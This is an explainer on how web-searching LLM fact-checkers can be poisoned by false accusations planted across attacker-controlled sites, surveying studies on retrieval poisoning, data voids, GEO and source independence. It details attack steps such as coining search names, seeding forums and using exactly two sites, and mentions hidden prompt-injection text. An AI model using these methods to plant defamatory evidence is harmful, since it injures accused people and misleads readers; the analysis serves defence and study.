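# LLM fact-checkers and accusations planted across sources an adversary controls

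## How a language model checks a claim, and what a planted accusation is

Researchers usually divide automated fact-checking into three steps, in which software picks out a claim, retrieves evidence and returns a verdict with reasons. According to *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), rule-based systems produced the first verdicts, followed by deep learning and more recently by large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Most people encounter automated fact-checking by pasting a rumour into a chatbot and asking if it is true, though they don't call it that. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) put the number of people who rely on chatbots for verification in the millions.

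A planted accusation is a false charge against a named person or organisation, published so that a later check will find it. Suppose a man wants a town councillor out of office. He invents a story that she took money from a builder and then voted for the builder's housing scheme. He publishes it on three websites he owns, which are made to look like a local paper, an anti-corruption blog and a trade newsletter. Weeks later, a resident hears the rumour and asks a chatbot whether the councillor took a bribe. The chatbot searches the web and finds what look like three outlets reporting the same news. The three sites form a controlled network, which is a set of sites, accounts or pages that one party runs or supplies but presents as separate. Matching stories across such a network are called fabricated agreement.

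### Why fact-checking systems search the web

A language model without search answers from its training data, which stop at some date, and it also invents things. *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives both as reasons for connecting a model to the web. The general technique is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model answers from documents fetched for the question as well as from its training. A search agent is a language model that issues its own web searches, reads the pages and writes an answer from them.

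Search can make a language model much better at checking claims. *OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, September 2026) reports scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. The model labeled 53.4% of them correctly without search and 77.0% with it. The average gain across six benchmarks was smaller, from 56.3% to 65.0%, and search lowered the model's scores on the health and climate benchmarks.

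GPT-5.4 may have made its large gain simply by finding the published verdicts. Wang and colleagues blocked fact-checking sites for the agents that used the researchers' search tool, but they report no such block for GPT-5.4, which used its maker's tool. DeVerna and colleagues saw this happen when they gave several models more than 6,000 claims that the American site PolitiFact had already judged. Search raised GPT-4o's macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each verdict label equal weight, by 0.50, but 46% of that search model's answers linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim. The gain should be smaller in the councillor's case, because nobody will have written such an article about a rumour in a small town. This is an inference, since DeVerna and colleagues tested only claims with a professional verdict already on the web.

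Search also brings new errors. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, had GPT-4o write news stories containing falsehoods, extracted 697 claims and asked GPT-4o to judge each one with and without Google results. With search, correct verdicts rose from 49% to 69% and refusals to judge fell from 45% to 16%, but wrong verdicts rose from 4.7% to 13%. Of the 532 false claims, the model accepted 29 as true without search and 68 with it. Nobody had planted evidence, and Yao and colleagues trace most of the wrong verdicts to irrelevant search results. The councillor's enemy would still rely on the same mechanism, because once a model answers from what it fetches, anybody who can publish a page can supply part of its evidence.

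### The councillor's case, stage by stage

The check starts with the wording of the claim. *INFACT* (Rothermel, Braun and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that first restates the claim in the light of its author, date and web address, and then writes ten questions. For the councillor, these might include whether she voted on the scheme, whether the builder paid her and whether the police opened a case. Other systems split the claim into sub-claims. Under the rule in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), the whole claim counts as supported only if every sub-claim does. The accuser still has to fake only the payment, because the councillor does sit on the council and did vote for the scheme, and the town's own minutes will support both points. At this stage the model has the sentence and perhaps its date and source, but no information about who started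 the rumour.

Next the model writes search queries, and small differences in wording matter. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) turned the published guidelines of the news agency AFP into instructions for a checking agent. On a claim about vaccine rules under Donald Trump, the agent with these instructions searched for statements and executive orders and reached the right verdict, while the agent without them searched for the topic and did not reach the right verdict. A query for the councillor's name plus "bribe" will tend to bring up pages that accuse her, while a query for the planning committee's minutes will bring up different pages. In Tian and colleagues' design, the part that runs the search receives only the query, not the claim, so it cannot take into account that it is handling an accusation against somebody.

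In the setup of Wang and colleagues, the agent then gets the search results as a ranked list of snippets and web addresses. Rothermel and colleagues instead searched a fixed collection of scraped pages and took the five whose text was closest in meaning to the query. Closeness in meaning shows that a page is on topic but doesn't indicate whether it is honest. The model sees three addresses and three snippets about a bribe, but not who registered the domains, who pays for them, or which story appeared first and served as the template for the others. Wang and colleagues also drop pages dated after the claim to keep hindsight out of the test, but the councillor's enemy published his pages before the resident asked, so they would pass this filter.

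The agent now decides which results to open, and it opens few of them. The agent that Wang and colleagues trained averaged 6.7 searches and 2.4 page visits per claim, and it got only snippets of the other results. A different model reads each visited page and gives the agent a summary written for the agent's stated goal. If the goal is to learn whether the builder paid the councillor, the summary will probably include the sum and the date but omit the signs a careful human reader would look for: the missing byline, the empty "About us" page and the paragraph that appears word for word on the other two sites.

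How the model weighs the pages depends on the design. For each question, the system of Rothermel and colleagues checks the search results in order, starting with the closest match, until one page yields a usable answer. It stores that answer with the page's address and moves on to the next question, so a single planted page can determine whether the record says the builder paid. Because the answers to different questions may come from different sites, the finished record could cite the fake newspaper as confirming the payment and the fake blog as confirming the motive. An agent that gathers all its findings before judging will instead have three pages that agree. Neither design gives the model provenance, the record of where a report came from and what it was copied or derived from.

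*Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) defines the task as follows. The model turns a claim *C* into sub-claims *c*₁, …, *c*ₖ, Google Search returns web text *w*, and the model produces its verdict from *C*, the sub-claims and *w*. Under this definition, who owns the sources and whether they copied each other can affect the verdict only if that information appears in *w* or the model already knows it.

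One could tell the model to check whether its sources are independent, meaning that their errors have no common cause such as a shared owner, informant or text. The AFP-based instructions of Chen and colleagues include steps for this. This is the right instruction, but the agent's tools on the open web were text search, image search, reverse image search and geolocation, and none returns the owner of a site. The agent would have to search for the owner without being prompted by its tools, and then find a page that correctly names them. The instructions as a whole raised accuracy on AVeriTeC by 2.2 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on the model, but the comparisons that Chen and colleagues ran between stages of the check do not show how much of this gain, if any, came from the advice on independence.

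The verdict comes last. Wang and colleagues use four labels: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough information. By their definition, "not enough information" does not imply that the claim is false. Choosing it is a form of abstention, which means returning "not established" instead of true or false. It is the right choice if the search turns up nothing solid about the bribe, but models seldom make it. On the AVeriTeC claims whose correct label was "not enough information", GPT-5.4 with search gave that label about a fifth of the time. The answer usually comes with reasons and links, although *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) describes an agent that must give a confidence score but can leave out the links. The resident gets "supported" and links to three different sites, which show where the chatbot read the story but not where the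 sites got it.

### What the adversary can and cannot do

A threat model is a description of an attacker's powers. The attacker here can register domains, write pages, choose their design and dates, and link them to each other. He cannot alter the model, its operator's instructions or how the search engine works, or edit other people's sites. These powers are modest enough that a person with a grudge and a little money could have them.

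Researchers would class what the councillor's enemy does as poisoning, which means adding false documents to the material a system retrieves or is trained on. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, a survey by Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes between writing misleading evidence, seeding a document collection, and using tricks to push a document up the results. He does the first two at once, with the open web as his collection, and may attempt the third through the wording of his pages.

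The planted accusations considered here reach the model through retrieval. A model may also have absorbed a false story in training, in which case it would accuse the councillor even with search switched off. LLM grooming, the practice of publishing propaganda in bulk so that language models absorb or retrieve it, is meant to work through both routes, and networks of false sites already exist that appear to do this. Planted accusations also differ from prompt injection, in which a page contains hidden instructions, such as a line in invisible type telling any AI system to declare the councillor guilty. A filter that looks for commands might catch prompt injection, but it would find nothing on the three fake sites, which contain only sentences written like ordinary news.

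Or the model may make up the bribe. Clicking on the citation often exposes the invention, because the page does not exist or does not contain the story. When the accusation is planted, the page exists and contains the story, and the chatbot has summarised it faithfully. Users are usually advised to check an answer against its sources, but in this case checking makes the resident more confident in the falsehood.

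### Why accusations are a hard case

Most town councillors are obscure, and models do badly on obscure subjects. Without search, GPT-4o gave no verdict, a wrong verdict or a right verdict for wrong reasons on 79.6% of the claims Yao and colleagues took from local news, compared with 38.9% of the national and international claims. The local claims concerned matters such as which park would host a free rave in Watertown, Massachusetts, so applying the result to bribery accusations is an inference. But models probably struggle with both for the same reason, which is that their training data contains little about the subject, so they must rely on search.

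Search may not help much either. A data void is a search topic with little reliable material, so whatever somebody publishes on it fills the results. The councillor's name together with "bribe" was a data void before the three sites went up. Even an empty result would have been a weak safeguard. In the study by Yao and colleagues, Google returned nothing for 114 of the claims, and GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them. But the man with the three websites does not have to rely on the model guessing, because his pages fill the results.

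Honest pages contradict many false claims. If someone posts a false oil price, the true price is on hundreds of sites. But honest outlets report events, so they don't publish stories saying that a councillor hasn't taken a bribe. If someone falsely accuses her of taking one, the only pages that address the question may be the ones that accuse her, until the rumour grows large enough for a reporter to look into it.

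If a model treated the silence of honest outlets as a refutation, it would clear the innocent councillor but also many guilty ones. This approach worked in one case reported by Chen and colleagues, whose agent found no primary source for a remark attributed to the American judge Amy Coney Barrett and labelled the claim "refuted", which was correct by the benchmark. But a confirmation hearing leaves a transcript and hours of video, so a missing quote is evidence against the claim, whereas bribes leave no such record. The same strictness also led the agent to the wrong verdict on a true claim about Nigeria's urban population. It found the figure in a presidential speech but required official statistics for the exact year, so it answered "not enough information".

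An error about the oil price misinforms the reader, but a wrong verdict on an accusation also harms the accused or the accuser. If the councillor took no bribe, "supported" pins a crime on her, and the resident can now repeat the accusation with links attached. If she did take the money and one local blogger found out, "refuted" makes the blogger look like a liar. Accuracy scores count every wrong label equally, whichever label it is and whoever it concerns. Wang and colleagues break their results down by dataset and by verdict, but not by whether a claim accuses anybody, so GPT-5.4's 77% can't be used to estimate how often it would label a false accusation against a councillor "supported".

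## How planted pages get in front of the model

The three fake stories about the councillor can mislead the chatbot only if its search returns at least one of them. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, treat this as a separate step and write the attacker's chance of success as a product:

P(answer repeats the planted claim) = P(search returns the planted text) × P(answer repeats the claim, given that the search returned it)

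In one experiment, the search returned the planted text in 60.6% of runs and the answer repeated the claim in 50.6% of those, so the claim reached the reader in 30.7% of all runs. The adversary can influence how often the search returns the text through what they write and where they post it.

### Matching the query

Search tools mostly find pages by keyword matching or dense retrieval, and many combine the two. Keyword matching scores a page by the query words it contains, with rare words counting for more. Dense retrieval turns the query and each page into long lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the pages whose lists are closest to the query's.

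Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, measured how often different search designs retrieve a false news story. They tested forecasting systems, in which a language model reads recent news and predicts an outcome such as a share price or the result of a vote. For each question, they had another model write a story about an invented event that favoured one answer, then added it to a fixed archive of about 3,000 to 4,500 passages of real news. Their attacker knows the question but can't see the model, the search tool or the queries.

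On stock-market questions, four simple systems put the planted story in front of the model in 2% to 4% of runs. A system that combined keyword matching with dense retrieval and then reranked the results did so in 15%. Zhang and Stadie attribute the difference to the keyword matching and the reranking, which favour stories about the exact company and event in the question.

Agents that search many times find the story far more often. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading systems from their published descriptions. In Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster, ten agents each write their own queries, while a system from xAI makes eight separate forecasts with Grok. On questions where the best single search found the story in 17% of runs, the rebuilt systems found it in 88% and 90%. This seems to be because different queries approach a subject from different angles. When the researchers wrote up one invented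 event as four different kinds of business story, a single search returned at least one version in 59% of runs, compared with 25% for four versions of the same kind. In the councillor's case, a query about the planning vote might bring up the fake trade newsletter, and a query about corruption the fake blog. This is an inference from business news, but it suggests that a more thorough agent is also more likely to find the planted pages.

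The 90% figure is probably too high for a widely covered topic on the open web, where a new page competes with far more than 4,500 passages and has to get past a commercial ranking system. It may be more accurate for a small-town politician who has very little written about them online.

Once the story was in a model's retrieved text, the model's forecast usually changed to match it. Zhang and Stadie placed the story at the top of the retrieved text for five models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. Depending on the model, 75% to 97% of the stock forecasts that had gone against the attacker's aim switched to match it. Some of these switches were noise, since 17% of forecasts also switched when the researchers ran the question again without the story. But a real news article in the same position changed only 22% of decisions, while the false one changed 64%, so most of the effect came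 from the invented event.

The political questions come closest to the councillor's case. When the two rebuilt systems ran their own searches on these questions, they retrieved the false story in 98% and 97% of runs and reversed 63% and 74% of the forecasts that had opposed it. A fact-checker would hopefully do better, since it can answer "not established", while a forecasting system has to produce a number and is meant to use the news.

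Zhang and Stadie's results give only limited support to that hope. Four models, shown one passage at a time, classified 98% of the false stories as fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine ones. Both kinds described events after the models' training ended, so the models had nothing to compare them with. A fact-checker would have the same problem with an accusation published last month.

The AIA Forecaster has a supervisor, a model that reads the agents' forecasts and can run further searches. In 29% of the attacked runs, the supervisor flagged that only one wire report supported the event or that the event was missing from other coverage. This rarely changed the result, because the supervisor's forecast replaces the agents' average only when its confidence is high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. A supervisor checking the story about the councillor would find three reports, so it would have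 less reason to flag the sourcing.

### Creating a data void with a name

An accuser can choose the words that people will search for. Suppose the councillor's enemy invents two names, calling his story "the Orchard Lane envelope" and saying that the proof is in "the Harcourt memo". The resident hears the rumour and types these names into the chatbot, which puts them in its query. No honest page contains either phrase, so a keyword search matches only the enemy's three sites, and the agent gets the same three if it searches for the memo to verify it. There was already a data void around the councillor and the word "bribe", but the enemy created this one by coining the names, and his pages fill it from the start. Nobody has measured the effect of coined names on accusations. The nearest evidence is Zhang and Stadie's finding that some search designs favour a story about exactly the event in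 question.

BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain filled a data void as a test in February 2026. As he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he published an article on his own little-visited website about a fictional hot-dog eating contest for technology journalists in South Dakota. He ranked himself first, above a mix of invented reporters and real ones who had given permission. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating the ranking as fact. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Google's record of public interest in the topic was a flat line, which made the topic easy to dominate.

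Germain also invented names and home cities for several traffic police officers supposedly famous for hula-hooping. His interviewer searched for them during the recording, and Google's AI summary described one of them, Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, as directing traffic with hoops.

So a single page by one person can be enough when no other page covers the subject, and the page can attach invented conduct to named people. The same approach might not work for a bribe, because a chatbot's developers may have trained it to be more careful about alleged crimes than about a hot dog contest. Germain didn't test that. He also asked about the contest as if it had happened, whereas the resident asks whether the bribe happened at all. But a real contest would have left photographs and social media posts, and their absence didn't stop the systems from repeating the claim. A lack of evidence for a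 secret payment is even less likely to stop them.

Another reporter, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, tried to take Germain's title with an article about a later contest in Paris, and failed. Germain guesses that he won because more pages already carried his version, including his own BBC article, which repeated the claim to debunk it. If he is right, a denial from the councillor's office could hurt her by adding another page that connects her name with the bribe. But he is guessing from one failed attempt, and half in jest.

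### New pages against established ones

In The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026), Qing Xiao, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly expects manipulation to be easiest on niche topics, where an AI system has little material to work with. The case he was commenting on went further, because the planted pages had real competitors.

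On 15 March 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV aired an undercover investigation of generative engine optimisation (GEO), the business of publishing material so that AI systems will cite it. At CCTV's request, a man who worked in GEO invented a fitness tracker called the Apollo-9, with "quantum-entanglement sensors" among its features. He used software that anybody could buy to produce more than ten fake articles, according to Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2026). TechRepublic's *China Probe*, citing the South China Morning Post, describes them as expert reviews, industry rankings and user feedback. The case is a commercial example of fabricated agreement, because one man's articles posed as the opinions of many people.

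The test question asked only for smart health bracelet recommendations and didn't mention the Apollo-9, the invented bracelet, according to City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI*. Two AI models still listed it near the top, even though real companies sell such bracelets and real reviewers write about them. An attacker therefore doesn't need a data void, though one makes the work easier.

The pages also worked quickly. China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) reports that inventing the product and spreading the reviews took a few hours, and that it took three days for several platforms to recommend it. A new page can't influence anything until the search engine has indexed it, which always involves some delay, as Zhang and colleagues note in their study of deep-research agents. They add that old pages may sink in the results or drop out of the index, but they measured neither effect.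 The delay was at most a few days in both live demonstrations, and the councillor's enemy had weeks.

The Apollo-9 is weaker evidence about accusations than the speed and the competition might suggest. A list of recommended products has room for one more, so the model could include the invented bracelet without rejecting anything a real reviewer had written. When it judges a bribery accusation, it has to decide between conflicting claims. CCTV's broadcast didn't name the chatbots, and the press accounts don't mention a comparison test with one fake article instead of ten. Germain succeeded with a single page, so the number of articles may have mattered less than having one that fitted the question. Similarly, in Zhang and Stadie's archive, eight paraphrased copies of a false story instead of one raised the chance that a search returned any of them only from 21% to 28%. Bulk publishing, which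 the Pravda network of pro-Russian sites does on a much larger scale, might still help on the open web, where the articles are on many different sites.

Corrections also reached the chatbots. Some users still got the recommendation the day after the broadcast, but according to The Star, most chatbots soon told users that the Apollo-9 wasn't a real product. This counts against the worry that a denial only strengthens the false claim. But this denial aired on one of national television's most prominent consumer programmes, and few people accused of taking a bribe have access to anything similar.

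### First place in the results

A model may give more weight to the search results it sees first. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested the effect of putting one false article at the top of the results. They had GPT-5 generate four small artificial webs, with a total of 15,476 articles on 77 sites, about laws, companies and people that don't exist. This meant that no model could answer the questions from memory, and that the researchers knew which statements were true in each web. They also discarded any question that GPT-5 answered correctly without searching in at least two of four attempts. They ran each of the remaining 587 questions ten times per condition.

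In the normal condition, the search tool ranked articles by relevance. In the adversarial condition, it also placed one false article, written for the question being asked, at the top of the first set of results, with the true articles still available below it. One question asked for the maximum fine under an invented law on AI agents in financial markets. At least four articles gave the correct figure of $2.5 million. The false article gave $8.7 million, cited a non-existent study called the "Whitfield–Sato Compliance Review", and described the correct figure as a common mistake.

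| Model | Correct, normal search | Correct, false article first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost nothing right in either condition. People did much better with the same search tool. On 50 questions from one of the worlds, they answered 98% correctly in the normal condition and 93% when the false article came first.

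The models did barely any more searching when the false article was present. GPT-5's average number of tool calls per question (searches and page visits) rose from 6.45 to 6.61, although it could have used up to 100 rounds. The instructions for every run also warned that individual articles might contain fabrications and advised the model to compare sources where possible.

Each model rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Shah and Ozgur report that confidence stayed high while accuracy fell sharply, though they show this in a chart without listing the averages. On the question about the fine, GPT-4o ran one search, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with a confidence of 90. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure. More searching would not have helped in those runs, because the model had already read the right answer.

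It is harder to say how much of this is due to the false article being ranked first. Shah and Ozgur didn't place it lower down, so their experiment can't separate the effect of its position from that of its content. They also didn't try a harmless article in first place, as Zhang and Stadie did with genuine news. In another test of search agents, rank made no significant difference. Shah and Ozgur tested six models, all from OpenAI, which has since released newer ones, and left open whether more elaborate instructions would have helped.

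The experiment was also easier for the models than the councillor's case would be. Several independent articles contradicted each false one, so a model that compared its sources could have found the truth. The resident's chatbot may find no such articles about the bribe, in which case the enemy's pages wouldn't have to outrank better ones to reach the top of the results.

### Platforms where anyone can post

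An attacker doesn't need their own website if they can add text to a page that search engines already rank highly. Zhang and colleagues studied this with three open-source deep-research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, which run many searches on a question and write a report with citations. They gave each agent 176 questions on 11 topics. Eight platforms with user-supplied content, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia, accounted for 16.7% of the URLs that Co-STORM retrieved, 18.7% for STORM and 23.4% for OmniThink. More than half of the pages from these platforms were on Reddit.

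These shares are probably higher than they would be for most subjects, because the researchers picked topics on which people like to ask strangers for advice, such as cancelling a subscription or finding a good brunch. Products also differ widely. Google's Gemini Deep Research drew 12.1% of its citations from the eight platforms, while OpenAI's equivalent drew 0.4%. Outsiders can see only what these two systems cite, and both may have read more pages from the platforms than they cited.

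Different questions repeatedly led to the same pages. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 questions comparing household products. An attacker who adds a comment to such a page doesn't have to guess how a user will phrase a question or what queries the agent will write.

Zhang and colleagues then simulated the attack without posting anything online. Their software intercepted the search results and added about 13 words to the snippet from one frequently retrieved page for each topic. In one case, the added words recommended a restaurant near Austin that doesn't exist. The searches returned the altered snippet in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the agent, and the invented name appeared in 22% to 37% of all reports. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 38% to 51%, because it covers only the runs in which the search returned the altered snippet.

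Longer pages offered little protection. When the agents received whole Reddit threads with the planted passage at the end, the passage made up less than 4% of everything they retrieved, but the invented name still appeared in 30% to 53% of the reports from runs that retrieved it. All three agents wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, and a stronger model might include the name less often.

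How often the agents repeated planted text also depended on its subject. When the search returned the planted text, they repeated an invented roadside assistance service in 45% to 100% of runs, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model was more sceptical about an unknown currency. It might be just as sceptical about an accusation of bribery, or it might repeat the accusation as readily as it did the roadside service if it found it in a thread full of complaints about the council. The experiment didn't test this, because none of the planted texts accused anybody.

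One of their results seems to contradict what Xiao said about niche topics. Searches for questions about weight-loss and muscle-growth supplements almost never returned the planted text. But this attacker could only add to pages that already turned up for several questions on a topic, and these topics had hardly any such pages. The councillor's enemy doesn't depend on them. He can post the accusation in a busy discussion of the housing scheme if there is one, or publish his own page and face little competition if there isn't.

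Moderators can also delete text planted on somebody else's platform, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test how long a planted comment would last. After they released a draft of their paper, the moderators of some supplement forums tightened their rules and reported that people were already trying such attacks. But to delete a false claim, a moderator has to recognise it as false. One editor on Chinese Wikipedia wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history, and nobody exposed them for more than a decade.

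## What agreement between sources is worth as evidence

Three stories about the councillor's alleged bribe look more convincing than one, and they should if three reporters investigated it separately. But they are worthless as evidence if one man invented them all. Usually neither the resident nor the chatbot can tell which has happened, but we can use probability theory to work out how much that uncertainty matters.

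### The bribe in numbers

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change the probability of a claim. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that the claim is true with the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, for illustration, that before any web search the probability that the councillor took a bribe is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and that a local outlet would report the bribe with probability 0.5 if it happened and 0.1 if it didn't. One report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, which moves the odds to 5 to 99, a probability of about 5%.

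When outlets are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Four weak reports, each with a ratio of 5, have a combined ratio of 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625. This raises the odds that a rumour is true from 1:99 to 625:99, or from a probability of 1% to about 86%.

*A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning about crimes, explains why relying on several weaker pieces of evidence can be safer than relying on one strong piece. A doubt that would discredit the strong piece barely affects the total of ten weaker ones. But this works only if each piece has its own way of being wrong. Two outlets that reprint a first outlet's story without checking it would do so whether or not the first outlet was right. Each reprint therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the three stories together leave the probability at about 5%.

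### When one party might control every outlet

The resident doesn't know whether the outlets are independent. Let *a* be the chance that one party controls all *n* of them and publishes the accusation regardless of the truth. The likelihood ratio for *n* matching reports is then

(*a* + (1 − *a*) × 0.5ⁿ) / (*a* + (1 − *a*) × 0.1ⁿ)

The table gives the resulting probability that the councillor took the bribe, starting from 1%.

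| Outlets reporting the bribe | Certainly independent | *a* = 0.1% | *a* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| 2 | 20% | 19% | 12% |
| 3 | 56% | 39% | 11% |
| 4 | 86% | 37% | 7% |
| 5 | 97% | 24% | 4% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 2% | 1% |

With *a* at 1%, the likelihood ratio peaks at about 13 with two reports, then falls towards 1, where the evidence makes no difference. Four reports give a probability of about 7% instead of 86%.

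Reports can match because honest outlets reached the same conclusion or because one party controls them all. If the councillor is innocent, four honest outlets all make the same mistake in about 1 in 10,000 cases, while one party controls all four in 1 in 100, so the stories are almost certainly planted. If she is guilty, four honest outlets all report it about 6% of the time, which is still more likely than the 1% chance of a controlled network. But ten honest outlets would all report even a real bribe only about 0.1% of the time. With ten matching reports, planting is therefore the likelier explanation whether or not she took the money, and planted stories look the same in both cases. After only four reports, the chance that one party controls the outlets has risen from 1% to about 93%.

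The same thing happens when the fault that sources share is accidental. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) applies this reasoning to police line-ups. In earlier experiments, witnesses picked out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. The paper uses these rates and assumes that a badly run line-up leads 90% of witnesses to the suspect, guilty or not. If one line-up in 10,000 is badly run, the probability of guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues suggest that this makes sense of a Talmudic rule under which the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judea, acquitted any defendant whom its judges condemned unanimously.

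The councillor's figures assume, among other things, that every outlet that could have reported the bribe did so. A search for the bribe returns only pages that mention it, so it doesn't show how many outlets printed nothing. If ten independent outlets cover the town and only four reported the bribe, the silence of the other six is evidence against it, and the probability that it happened drops from 86% to about 16%.

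The formula also treats a controlled network as equally likely to appear whether the councillor is guilty or innocent. That may be wrong in either direction. An enemy with real proof could take it to a reporter, so fake sites may be more likely when there is no proof. In that case, a long run of matching stories would count slightly in her favour. But a corrupt councillor probably has more enemies, which could make fake sites more likely if she is guilty.

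The fall after two reports depends on the assumption that honest outlets miss half of all true stories. They would be unlikely to miss a conviction in court, so for a conviction the likelihood ratio would level off instead of falling. But it can never exceed 1/*a*, because its numerator is at most 1 and its denominator is at least *a*. If *a* is 1%, the limit is 100, which would raise a probability of 1% to about 50%. More reports can't raise it further unless something about the outlets makes common control less likely.

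The biggest weakness of using a fixed *a* is that common control often becomes less likely as outlets are added. With the figures used here, agreement keeps gaining value as evidence if the chance of common control more than halves with each new outlet. That chance surely falls this fast for national newspapers with different, well-known owners, but not for unfamiliar websites, because someone who has three can add a fourth for little more than the price of a domain name. Finding out who is behind two of the sites would help the resident more than finding a fifth site.

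An adversary also chooses *n*, whereas nobody does in a badly run line-up. If a reader used this formula with *a* at 1%, the councillor's enemy would do best to plant the accusation on only two sites. A reader who expected this should be more suspicious when exactly two sites agree.

### Different-looking sources and independent sources

People often judge independence by how different sources look. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) compares two groups of three analysts who all predict that a company will default on its debts. In the first group, one analyst has read the audited accounts, another has seen payment data from the company's banks, and the third has interviewed its suppliers. In the second group, the analysts offer different, detailed arguments that all derive from one credit-rating report. Both groups make three predictions, but only the first has three separate sources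 of evidence.

Like the second group, the sites accusing the councillor have different names, formats and styles but only one author. Independent sources can also look alike. Suppose one reporter sees the builder's accounts and another sees the councillor's bank statement, and both write that the builder paid her £5,000 on 3 May. Their sentences might match word for word, and a filter that removes duplicates would then discard the kind of agreement that is useful as evidence.

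Bara tested a filter of this sort. A small language model read short memos about invented companies and estimated each company's revenue. Bara then took sets of four estimates, based on either one piece of evidence or four separate ones, and attached explanations in either similar or different wording. A program grouped the explanations by similarity to count the sources. Changing the wording moved its average count by 1.4, while going from one real source to four moved it by only 0.04, which was indistinguishable from zero.

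At every threshold, the program either merged at least 85% of the pairs that came from different sources or split at least 85% of the pairs that shared a source. Bara designed the explanations to mislead, so these figures don't measure how often similarity misleads in ordinary use. But misleading wording is the case that matters for planted accusations, because the adversary writes all the text.

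### Circular reporting and partial checking

Sources can share an error without sharing an owner. In circular reporting, other outlets repeat a single report, and their repetition is then mistaken for confirmation. For example, the fake anti-corruption blog might publish the accusation, and a real but short-staffed local newspaper might write it up. The fake trade newsletter then cites the newspaper, and the blog adds that the press has confirmed its story. The newspaper is honest and has a different owner, so it would pass any check on who controls it, but its article is still based on the invented accusation. Circular reporting can happen by accident, but publicists and propagandists also cause it deliberately by placing a story with a minor outlet in the hope that larger ones will repeat it.

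The newspaper may do some checking of its own. Suppose it repeats the blog's story unchecked half the time and otherwise investigates independently, with the usual probabilities of publishing: 0.5 if the bribe happened and 0.1 if it didn't. Once the blog has published, the probability that the newspaper also publishes is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 if the bribe happened, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 if it didn't. Its report then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, compared with 5 for a fully independent one. Checking half the time gives much less than half the evidence because the reader can't tell whether this story was checked. If the reporter states what was checked, and the reader has reason to believe it, the report is stronger evidence.

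Sharing a tip is also much less of a problem than sharing evidence. If the blog's story prompted the newspaper to investigate, but the newspaper published only after finding the payment through its own inquiries, its report still has the full ratio of 5.

For numerical estimates, Bara gives a formula for partial dependence. When *m* reports are equally correlated and their errors follow a normal distribution, they are worth

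*m* / (1 + ρ(*m* − 1))

independent reports. Here ρ is the proportion of each report's error variance that it has in common with the others. If ρ is one third, 32 reports are worth 2.8 independent ones, and no number of reports can be worth more than three.

In Bara's experiment, ρ would have been about one third if the model had made new mistakes each time it read a memo. But it tended to misread the same memo in the same way, which raises ρ to roughly 0.8 on Bara's figures and makes 32 readings worth about 1.2 independent ones. When Bara combined 32 readings of one memo as if they were independent, the 95% ranges contained the true revenue only 26% of the time. Treating 16 reports as independent caused no such problem when each was based on a separate piece of evidence. The memos were simple and fictional, but the result suggests that a fact-checking system gains very little by having several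 copies of one model read the same page.

### What the reports can't reveal

Bara also proves that no rule can reliably tell copies from independent reports by their content alone. For example, two sources that are each right 70% of the time might agree on a question whose two possible answers were equally likely beforehand. The probability that they are right is 70% if the second report is a copy of the first and about 84.5% if it is independent. The reports are identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only their content must give the same probability in both, and it will be off by at least 7 percentage points in one of them.

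The gap is much wider for the councillor. Four matching reports should lead to 5% if three of them are copies and 86% if all four are independent, so any single answer must be off by at least 41 points in one of the two cases. A reader who knew how common each situation is, which *a* represents in the earlier formula, could still do well on average, but the articles can't be relied on to supply that number. Bara accepts that similar wording can be a clue to copying, but not a generally reliable one.

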